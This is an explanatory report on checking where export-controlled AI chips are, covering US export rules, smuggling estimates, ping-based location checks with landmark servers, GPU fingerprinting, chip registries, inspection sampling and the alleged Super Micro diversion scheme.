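# What location checks on AI chips can and cannot reveal about the work the chips do

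## What is location verification for AI chips, and what is it for?

Location verification is any method of confirming where an AI chip physically is, using signals, inspections or certified records. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. The United States restricts exports of the most capable chips, mainly to keep them out of China, but smugglers still take them there. Location verification is meant to expose this smuggling. An inspector can read serial numbers in a data centre, or a trusted server at a known place can time how long a chip takes to respond, which limits how far away the chip can be. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The act would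 require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad.

### Which chips the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the country's export controls, decides licence applications and investigates violations. It first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, citing concerns about how China would use them. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS pointed to the "vast resources" that Beijing had put into modernising its armed forces, including through military-civil fusion, the policy of using civilian technology for military ends. The rule addressed this concern about use mostly by restricting where the chips could go, which is the source of much of the difficulty with location checks.

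BIS sorts goods by control number (Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN), and two numbers matter for AI. Number 3A090 covers the chips. Number 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain those chips, in the wording reproduced in Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). In practice, these are mostly servers.

The main test for 3A090 is speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula for a chip's "total processing performance":

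2 × (peak multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

A chip that performs 300 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, which is enough to put it in the stricter of two tiers. A score of 1,600 is enough if the chip also has high performance for its silicon area. The lower tier includes somewhat slower or less dense chips. Processors not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both tiers unless they reach 4,800, which exempts the slower gaming cards. A chip advanced enough to fall under these controls is called a covered chip.

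Chips that fall under a control number can still be exported, but the exporter needs a licence for certain destinations and customers. In 2022 the new chip controls applied to China alone. By autumn 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the licence requirement covered about 40 countries. It also applied to companies anywhere in the world with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo. A November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and extended the controls to some data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies.

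China is not wholly closed to AI chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, although Eastland reports that Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling them there. "Permitted country" therefore means a country to which an exporter may lawfully send the chip in question, with a licence or without needing one.

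### How a chip drops out of view

BIS knows fairly well which chips leave the United States but much less about what happens to them afterwards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the usual routes. Nvidia sells some chips directly to customers and others through server builders such as Super Micro and Dell. Still others go through a handful of large distributors, which sell them to small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips, which means moving them to a place or user that their export authorisation does not allow. The foreign reseller is also liable under US law, but building a case against it requires company records held abroad and, often, the help of a foreign government.

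The licence applications and export filings that BIS already holds record cumulative shipments, so they cannot show which chips are in a particular data centre today. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory log. One programme for pre-approved foreign data centres did require such logs, with a report twice a year, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists it among the authorisations that BIS abolished in November 2026.

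BIS is also short of money for export enforcement. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the likely profit from three smuggling cases reported in the press at $140 million, and the agency's annual export enforcement budget at $55 million. The Trump administration has since requested $450 million for all of BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap.

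In-person inspections are no guarantee either. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men with ties to Super Micro for conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme involved replacing the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. These are allegations, but they explain why people who work on enforcement want evidence from the chip itself rather than from a sticker on its case.

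### How many chips go astray

Nobody has a count of diverted AI chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls diversion "indisputable" but acknowledges that its exact volume is unknown. The few existing estimates measure different things.

CNAS estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, the median of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its analysts modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy modest lots from resellers in third countries; in the other, a genuine cloud company acts as a front, buys in bulk and sends part of the order on to China. The analysts took inputs from press reports where they could and guessed the rest, and they warn that the result is an extrapolation from known cases, not a count of confirmed ones. If the median is right, smuggling supplied about a tenth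 of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, though the estimated range is 1 to 40 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and uses a different unit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (a 90 per cent interval). The median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. For example, Epoch converts 50,000 chips that allegedly went missing from a single Singaporean company, Megaspeed, into about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Because the periods and units differ, the estimates of 660,000 and 140,000 do not show that smuggling grew nearly fivefold. For 2024 alone, counted in chips, Epoch's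 median is 169,000, which is close to the CNAS figure, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch borrowed part of its model from CNAS.

Epoch's estimate also draws on public allegations of diversion that add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, some 252,000 of them from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. To estimate a total from these allegations, Epoch had to assume what share of smuggling comes to light. It used a range of 10 to 80 per cent, with a middle value of 25 per cent that draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Customs data provide a check that does not depend on this assumption. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page added a comparison of trade records for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale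 smuggling, though customs totals cannot show which chips were in the servers.

The trade is real and probably large, but the evidence doesn't support a single figure for its size. Epoch's estimate covers chips that physically entered China. It deliberately excludes chips that stay in a data centre elsewhere while Chinese customers use them over a network. Even a perfect location check would find nothing wrong with those chips, because they haven't moved.

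### Where, who and what for

Avellar and Grunewald divide the checking of export controls into three questions, and the division is worth keeping.

- Where is the chip? End-location verification establishes whether a controlled chip is still in a place, or at least a country, that its authorisation allows.
- Who is using it? End-user verification establishes whether the organisations that buy the chip, or gain access to its computing power, are legitimate.
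- What are they using it for? End-use verification establishes whether the computing power is going to a prohibited purpose.

Knowing where a chip is leaves open who is using it and for what. Suppose a van-hire firm fits trackers to its vans, and the hire contract forbids taking them abroad. If the tracker shows a van in Leeds, the firm has good evidence that the van is in the country, but it doesn't know who is driving or what the van is carrying. If the tracker shows the van in Rotterdam, the customer has breached the contract, whoever is driving and whatever the load. Similarly, finding a chip in a forbidden country without a licence is enough to establish a violation, but finding it where it should be reveals little else.

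US export rules already cover where chips are, who uses them and for what purpose. Some restrictions apply to listed countries, and others follow Chinese-headquartered companies around the world. Americans who help to train an AI model may also need a licence if they know that the work will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of an organisation based in an arms-embargoed country. The tools for checking compliance are much better for location than for use. Avellar and Grunewald rate both timing a chip's replies and on-site inspection as highly effective for establishing location, and they rate their two methods for checking use as medium and low. The ratings rest on the researchers' judgement, not on tests, but the ordering is probably right because a chip's location is easier to check than its user's intentions.

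### What a chip might be doing

A chip's workload is whatever it is computing at a given moment. The chip may be training an AI model, answering users' queries to a finished one, or simulating the weather. The largest AI workloads are the training runs that produce foundation models, which are large models trained on a broad range of text, images or other data so that people can adapt them to many tasks. A leading developer may use thousands of chips for months on one such run.

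Adapting a finished model is a much smaller job than training it from scratch. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset to improve it at one kind of work. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general language model on its own discharge letters. A conversion run is a fine-tuning run that turns a civilian model to a military or other prohibited purpose. For example, a developer could continue training a model that estimates crop yields from satellite photographs, using labelled pictures of air-defence radars. The data and purpose change, but the chips, software and building can all stay the same.

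To compare jobs of such different sizes, researchers count FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a fractional part. Avellar and Grunewald work out the total for a job by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the running time in seconds and the number of chips. Take a server with eight chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at half its peak for a week:

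8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 604,800 ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

The 3A090 thresholds are based on a chip's speed (FLOP per second), not on the amount of work it does (FLOP). They determine which chips need an export licence, but they don't limit how much work a chip does, or what kind, once it has lawfully arrived.

The smuggling estimates concern hundreds of thousands of chips, enough to matter to a country trying to build its own foundation models. Some of the uses that worry governments most may need far fewer. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge in a footnote that the computation required for some of them, including the development of weapons of mass destruction, "may not be exceptionally large", so certain actors could find enough at home or through smuggling. Someone who needs one server for a week may not have to smuggle anything if they can use a server in a permitted country. It is therefore unclear how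 much knowing where chips are limits what people do with them, especially for small jobs.

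## How can a chip prove where it is?

A chip can show that it is near a particular server by answering that server quickly. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a few thousandths of a second must have come from nearby. This method, called delay-based or ping-based location verification, shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server but doesn't give its address. That is often enough for export controls, because the question is usually whether the chip could be in China.

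Most of the timing methods come from research on cloud storage, where customers wanted to know that a provider had not quietly moved their data abroad to save money. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) shows how to apply them to export-controlled chips. Later designs build on this report, which was published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

### Why not satellite positioning?

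El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares chip location checks to Apple's Find My service, which shows people where they left their phone or headphones. The purpose is similar, but a lost phone reports its own position, and self-reported positions are a poor way to check on a smuggler.

Satellite positioning has the same weakness, because a GPS receiver calculates its own position and reports it, so a distant regulator has to trust both the receiver and the signals it receives. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to imitate. Brass and Aarne cite one demonstration that cost about $200, and another in which researchers from the University of Texas at Austin steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Metal and radio interference in data centres also make reception difficult. Phone masts and wifi networks can locate a device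 too, but they rely on insecure protocols, and the chip would probably need an antenna that its designers have little room for.

Delay-based methods are much less precise than GPS. Brass and Aarne put their precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, compared with 3 to 100 metres for GPS. The advantage of delay-based methods is that the regulator's server measures the delay with its own clock.

Satellites may still help at data centres close to a border. An undated, unsigned follow-up to Brass and Aarne's report, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests adding authenticated signals there, such as those from Europe's Galileo satellites. Owners would have to install the antennas. The follow-up draws on interviews with seven academics but does not claim to represent their views.

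### A challenge and a timed reply

The check needs trusted servers at known places, called landmark servers. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

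A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The secret key produces the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but cannot produce one. The manufacturer puts the secret key into the chip at the factory and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that chip. Nvidia's data-centre chips already use such keys for attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity. The random number must be new each time, or a recording of an old answer would pass.

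The check needs both the signature and the timing. A valid signature shows which chip replied, but the chip could be anywhere in the world. A fast reply shows only that something nearby answered.

Most AI chips cannot communicate over a network on their own, so in the follow-up design the server's ordinary processor relays the messages. That processor must not have access to the AI chip's key, or it could sign replies itself. The first landmark then gives the chip's address to other landmarks in the region, and each takes its own timings. A landmark would typically take 20 and keep the shortest, because network congestion can only make a reply slower.

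Either the regulator or the chip's owner can start a location check. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could periodically ask exporters or owners to run a check against the nearest landmark. Brass and Aarne stress that the mechanism would let owners make verifiable claims about their chips and would not permit invasive, unilateral monitoring. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that complying with export controls would be less of a burden for owners who can show that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers.

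### From milliseconds to kilometres

The arithmetic is short:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

The round-trip time is halved because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. Using the fibre speed assumes that the message travelled only through fibre. The vacuum speed is a physical limit, so it gives a safer bound but a larger circle of possible locations.

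Suppose a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 2 milliseconds. The chip is within ½ × 2 × 200 = 200 km if the signal travels at its speed in fibre, and within 300 km if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere else in mainland China. Even at the vacuum speed, any reply faster than about 13 milliseconds would rule out Hainan.

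The same reply doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore, because a 200 km circle also includes the Malaysian state of Johor and several Indonesian islands. If the export authorisation names a single data centre in Singapore, someone could move the chip across the causeway to Malaysia and it could still reply in 2 milliseconds.

Brass and Aarne work through two cases with real network measurements, assuming that the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Signals to a chip in Tokyo take an average of 4.665 milliseconds each way. At the speed of light in fibre, that puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If a Japanese buyer has resold the chip to Shanghai, signals take 24.24 milliseconds each way, which puts it within 4,848 km. A regulator would know only that the chip could be in China, but would have a reason to investigate.

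Using the vacuum figure in the Tokyo case increases the radius to about 1,400 km, which reaches into north-eastern China, although Tokyo is only about 400 km from Osaka. An honest owner in Tokyo would fail to clear the chip, and the remedy would be a landmark in Tokyo. After some experiments with real timings, Brass and Aarne suspected that the vacuum figure might fail to clear chips relatively close to a landmark in more than half of cases. This safer bound is therefore practical only with a fairly dense network of landmarks.

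### Near a border

Singapore is an easy case because it is far from restricted territory. Brass and Aarne's example of a harder case is Gdansk, in Poland, which is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Suppose a data centre in Gdansk answers a landmark in Warsaw. Both Gdansk and the city of Kaliningrad are about 280 km from Warsaw. Even if the signal travelled in a straight line at the full speed of light in fibre, the round trip would take 2.8 milliseconds and give a radius of 280 km, so no timing from Warsaw, however good, could tell the two cities apart.

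A landmark in Gdansk solves the problem. If the chip replies in 0.3 milliseconds, it is within 30 km of the landmark assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre, or within 45 km assuming the speed of light in a vacuum. Neither circle reaches the Russian border. In general, the landmark has to be further from the nearest restricted territory than the radius of the circle.

Messages between a chip and a nearby landmark may still travel a long way, because internet traffic follows commercial arrangements between network operators. Brass and Aarne give the example of a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500. They also cite an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. A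 356-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km of the landmark, which rules out nowhere, because no two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

The follow-up design therefore calls for landmarks that connect directly to the internet providers chip owners use, and for especially dense coverage around Taiwan and South Korea.

### What a slow reply means

A late reply only makes the circle bigger. If congestion adds 10 milliseconds to the 2-millisecond reply in Singapore, the radius grows from 200 km to 1,200 km on the fibre figure. The larger circle still contains the chip but locates it less precisely. A chip in Shanghai therefore can't use delay to pass for one in Singapore, because that would require a faster reply. With several landmarks, the chip must be inside every circle, and added delay can only enlarge the area where they overlap.

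Brass and Aarne therefore propose a fixed limit, in milliseconds, on how long the reply can take. If it takes longer, the regulator cannot rule out that the chip is in a restricted location, and the owner has to explain the delay.

This protection holds only if the landmark uses the time to set an upper limit on distance. Many published systems instead estimate where a device most probably is, and the follow-up design is closer to these. Its landmarks would regularly time one another across known distances and fit a curve that lies above about 95 per cent of the results. A landmark would then use the curve to convert a delay into an estimated maximum distance. The circles would be much smaller, but about 5 per cent of observations would lie beyond the curve, so a circle could exclude the chip's true location. To allow for this, the design compares measurements taken over hours or days and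 flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

The number of landmarks needed depends on their purpose. The follow-up design cites experiments that used 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States to estimate positions to within about 100 km. Those experiments located ordinary computers, so they are only a guide to how well the method would locate AI chips in data centres. For the narrower task of ruling out that a chip is in a restricted country, Brass and Aarne think several dozen landmarks would cover the world. Regions far from China and Russia would need only a few each, while East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia would need about one for each large city or subregion.

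### A prototype, and what a network would cost

Avellar and Grunewald report a successful prototype of the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, though they call it rudimentary. Nvidia has since built its own version, which The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes as optional software that times messages to Nvidia's servers. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), Nvidia now requires specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service, which includes a location check.

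AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that these systems need no new hardware because the chips already contain the necessary communication hardware. Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software. A prototype cannot show how often a worldwide network would fail to clear honest owners, and Brass and Aarne's experience with the vacuum figure suggests that this could be the harder problem.

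The cost estimates vary, but none is large. In 2024 Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They put the cost of each landmark at $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these figures "extremely tentative". For 36 landmarks over three years, that comes to $270,000 to $810,000.

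Avellar and Grunewald give higher figures of under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They credit both to Brass and Aarne, but the 2024 report has no such figure for landmarks. At that report's running costs per server, $2.5 million a year would pay for at least 380 landmarks, so Avellar and Grunewald either assume a much bigger network or include costs that Brass and Aarne left out. Even $12.5 million a year is less than a tenth of the $140 million that CNAS estimated as the likely profit from three smuggling cases.

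According to Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a CSET study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged ping-based checks and physical inspections to be the best available ways to check a chip's location. A companion analysis, summarised on CSET's *Export Controls* page, found ping-based checks the more cost-effective of the two and recommended adding a small number of inspections. The analysis compared only those two methods, so it doesn't show that ping-based checks are the cheapest option overall. The recommendation still makes sense, because a landmark can check thousands of chips remotely and inspectors can examine chips that are switched off.

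### What a valid reply depends on

A correct signature shows that the chip itself replied only if nobody else has a copy of its secret key. The owner has the chip on the premises and can spend as long as they like trying to extract the key. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the chip features that protect these keys to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access.

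The landmarks must also report accurate times, but they are ordinary servers, and an intruder who controlled one could make it report false ones. Brass and Aarne recommend locked cages and machines that run nothing else, and they worry about landmarks inside countries that might want to tamper with them. The follow-up design would tolerate a limited number of compromised landmarks by comparing their results with the rest. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers set up the network, which would mean trusting the company that sold the chips to time their replies.

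How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is trying to cheat. Brass and Aarne borrow a three-level scale of chip owners. "Minimally adversarial" owners, such as American technology companies, spend little on cheating and are very averse to being caught. "Covertly adversarial" owners, such as international shell companies, will spend more but still want to avoid detection. "Openly adversarial" owners, such as hostile states, have large resources and don't mind being caught. Brass and Aarne conclude that even the best delay-based methods would not reliably locate chips in every case if the owner is covertly or openly adversarial. They still expect the checks to deter most shell companies, because a false location has to look right every time. For hostile states, the checks would mainly make cheating more expensive and occasionally embarrassing.

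Location checks have been compared to a spam filter, which is worth having even though it misses some well-disguised messages. That seems a fair standard for the smuggling that CNAS and Epoch AI describe, much of which runs through resellers and front companies. But the comparison relies on a forecast of how smugglers would behave, and a prototype run on chips whose operators co-operate does not test that forecast.

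### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose a way to identify a chip without a stored key. No two chips are made exactly alike, and the tiny differences affect how they run. A chip's behaviour could therefore identify it, much as crooked letters can identify a typewriter.

Their test is a race between the many small processing units that work in parallel inside a GPU, the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI. Each unit repeatedly tries to read a shared counter and add one to it, and records the number it finds. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from one chip to the next, so the full list of recorded numbers serves as a fingerprint. A starting number, or seed, determines which part of each unit takes part in each round and how long it waits. Each new seed produces a new fingerprint, so old answers can't be reused.

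Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the race with many seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. After the sale, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds, check the returned fingerprint against the stored one, and time the reply.

Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented through a cloud service. They ran the race ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each seed, they put eight of a chip's ten runs on the register and used the other two as tests. Matching each test fingerprint to the closest one on the register for the same seed identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they ran the test twice and used the better match, they identified the right chip every time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

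These results are good for a first attempt, but the sample is small, and Tee and Happel say the method is not ready to use. A single-run error rate of 1.2 per cent would mean about 1,200 misidentified chips in every 100,000. The test was also easier than the real job because the right chip was always on the list, so the program only had to choose the best match out of 24. A landmark has to determine whether a reply came from one particular chip or from something else, which requires a threshold for how close a match must be. Fingerprints from different chips were mostly clearly different, which is encouraging, but repeated runs on the same chip occasionally varied a lot.

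Nobody knows yet whether the fingerprint a manufacturer records at the factory would stay the same through shipping and years of running hot. Tee and Happel list transport, temperature and switching the chip off and on among the things still to test. The scheme also fails if someone can predict a chip's fingerprint without the chip, or produce it faster than expected. Tee and Happel say that ruling this out would take several rounds of deliberately attacking the scheme and fixing its weaknesses.

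Timing may be the biggest difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the reply time to get the signal's travel time. If the run time varies by just 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, the uncertainty in the radius is 2,900 km at the speed of signals in fibre, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan. The paper doesn't report how steady the run time was, which matters as much for location checks as the accuracy does.

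### When a chip does not answer

A chip has to be switched on and connected before it can answer a location check, whatever it uses to identify itself. Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay-based checks start working only once somebody has installed the chip in a data centre and put it on the network. The checks therefore cannot detect diversion while a chip is in transit, for example in a shipping container or a warehouse.

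After installation, a chip may still be silent for many reasons. It may be broken, or the owner may have sold or scrapped it. The data centre's firewall may also be blocking the messages, as firewalls normally do with unexpected traffic from outside unless the owner has changed the settings. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, an operator with 2,000 chips would lose about nine a year, so nine chips going silent over twelve months would not be surprising. If 500 went silent in the same week, that would be worth contacting the operator about, though a power cut or a change of network provider could still explain it.

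Smugglers would presumably leave a location check unanswered rather than fake a response. A data centre in China can run diverted chips without ever connecting them to a landmark, and the regulator would see the same thing as if the chips were sitting in a warehouse. A deadline for the first check after delivery would help, because missing it would be grounds for an inspection, but the chips could be anywhere by then.

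A harsher response is to make chips slow down or stop working if they fail to verify their location. The follow-up design suggests this, but only after thorough testing of the system's accuracy and security. That caution is warranted because, if compliant chips failed as often as Brass and Aarne feared based on the vacuum figure, automatic shutdowns would disrupt many lawful owners' work. The chip would also need its own reliable clock to measure the time since its last successful check.

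Short of that, a regulator has to judge each missing response individually. The follow-up design would have owners report when they resell or retire a chip, which would explain some of them. For the rest, the regulator needs to know which chips should be responding and from where, which a chip registry would record.

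## What does a registry of chips add?

A chip registry is a central record of AI chips that lists each one's serial number, owner and authorised site. A landmark server can show that a particular chip responded from within 200 km of Singapore, but a regulator needs the registry to tell whether that chip should be there and whether other chips should have responded but didn't. BIS has no such registry, and Avellar and Grunewald propose that it create one.

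### What an entry would hold

Brass and Aarne, who credit the idea to 2023 papers by Shavit and Baker, suggest that a registry entry might contain a unique identifier such as the serial number, the company that bought the chip, and the site or country where it runs. An entry would also need a history of transfers, because otherwise a lawful resale would look the same as a theft. For timed checks, it would also need the chip's public key.

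Suppose the registry lists a chip as owned by a cloud company in Frankfurt and authorised to run there. The chip then answers a landmark in Singapore in 2 milliseconds. The timing alone raises no concern, because it shows that the chip isn't in China. Comparing it with the registry entry reveals an unreported move of about 10,000 km. The company may have opened a Singapore site and forgotten to report the move, but the regulator now has a reason to ask and knows which company to contact.

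The list matters even more when chips don't reply. If 9,900 chips at a site answer correctly, the landmark has 9,900 good results and no sign of trouble. Only someone who knows that the site should hold 10,000 will notice that 100 are missing.

Brass and Aarne also suggest watching for a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time, which could mean that someone has moved it. A new network connection could change the reply time too, so a record of reported moves would help to tell the two apart. They expect, though nobody has tested this, that a registry would make faking locations on a large scale impractical for most cheats other than states, presumably because each false reply would have to fit the site on record.

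Their example of a similar system is the equipment register that mobile networks use. Every phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones. The comparison makes the chip registry look slightly more effective than it is. A thief has to connect a stolen phone to a network to get much use from it, so its number gets checked, whereas a smuggled chip need never contact a landmark. A list of stolen chips would catch very few of them, so the registry has to list every chip that should reply.

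### The records that exist already

BIS could fill in part of a registry from its licence applications and export filings, but these cover past shipments, not which chips are in a building now.

The Data Center Validated End User programme for pre-approved foreign data centres came closest to providing a current record, because it required inventory logs and half-yearly reports. Two months before BIS ended the programme, Avellar and Grunewald cited these requirements as a precedent that the agency could extend to other owners.

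The programme only ever covered operators that BIS had approved, and its reports were six months apart, leaving time for large diversions in between. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers sent $510 million worth of servers to China in roughly three weeks.

Inspectors can sometimes detect a problem without a registry. Avellar and Grunewald point out that if a company has bought far more chips than its building could house, something is probably wrong, whatever the chips' serial numbers. To find smaller discrepancies, inspectors need to know which chips they are looking for.

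### Asking for a chip back

An inventory log is the owner's own account, so the regulator needs some way to test it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests, in which BIS would pick serial numbers from the registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Owners would have to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send the chip from somewhere it shouldn't be. Staff would check the chip against the records and send it back, and BIS could lend a replacement in the meantime. A late, missing or tampered chip would lead to an investigation or an inspection.

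The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. It isn't proof, because 48 hours is long enough to fly a single chip from Shanghai to Singapore. But a smuggler has usually sold the chip, and would have to persuade the buyer to take it out of a working server and hand it back. That might be possible for one chip but would be much harder for thirty at once.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number on it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

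### How many chips to check

Checking every chip by hand at a large site would take too long, so a regulator would check a random sample. The chance of finding at least one gap is approximately:

1 − (1 − share of chips checked)^(number of chips missing)

If an inspector checks 300 chips, picked at random from the 10,000 a site should hold, each missing chip has a 97 per cent chance of being left out of the sample. If 100 chips are missing, the chance that all of them are left out is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of noticing. If only 8 are missing, the number in a typical server, that chance is 0.97⁸, or about 78 per cent, so the inspector has only about a 22 per cent chance of noticing.

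| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chance of noticing if 5 are checked | If 300 are checked | If 3,100 are checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 22% | 95% |
| 100 | 5% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Sampling therefore finds large diversions but often misses the diversion of a single server. To have the same chance of noticing one missing server as of noticing 100 missing chips, the inspector would have to check almost a third of the site.

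The 22 per cent figure is optimistic because it applies only if the inspector picks chips one at a time, which would mean opening about 270 of the site's 1,250 servers to check 300 chips. Opening 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each would cover slightly more chips, but would give only a 3 per cent chance (38 in 1,250) of picking the missing server.

Repeating the check helps if the chips stay away. Twelve separate monthly samples of 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of noticing a server that was gone all year. The chance would be much lower for a server that was away for a fortnight.

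The same arithmetic raises a problem for return requests. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the requests would be little trouble because data centres already replace faulty chips, and the programme would add only a small fraction to that work. At the failure rate they cite, 0.45 per cent a year, a site of 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year. Recalling 300 would be nearly seven times as much work. A programme that added only a small fraction might recall five chips a year, which would expose an owner who had sold half the site but would almost certainly miss a single server. Return requests are better suited to catching front companies that have sold most of what they bought. Timed checks avoid the sampling problem because a landmark can check all 10,000 chips, as long as they are switched on and connected.

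### When the serial numbers match

These percentages hold only if an inspector who looks for a missing chip notices that it's missing. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants made an effort to prevent inspectors from noticing.

In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw and Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, worked with a broker, Willy Sun, to sell servers to Chinese customers through an unnamed company in South-East Asia. That company ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants and the buyer's executives prepared false documents naming the buyer as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the orders, and that a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked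 boxes for shipment to China.

To hide the gap, the defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Some were there for an August 2025 audit by Super Micro's own staff. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them, as surveillance cameras filmed them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this to December 2025 and reports that, according to the indictment, Sun lied to a Commerce Department officer during the visit. The Justice Department's announcement does not say whether the officer believed him.

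No court has reached a verdict on these allegations. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea settles those charges against him but is not a finding against the other two men. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*, and the Justice Department described Chang as a fugitive when it announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant.

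A registry alone would not have exposed the replicas. If their stickers carried the serial numbers on record, every sticker an inspector checked would have matched the registry, whether the inspector checked 30 or 3,000.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then switching on a sample of chips to verify their identity cryptographically. A replica would fail this test because it has no secret key. They also suggest that inspectors confirm that equipment works, check the labels for tampering, and compare the credentials of the people showing them round with a list supplied in advance. The credential check responds to an allegation that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant.

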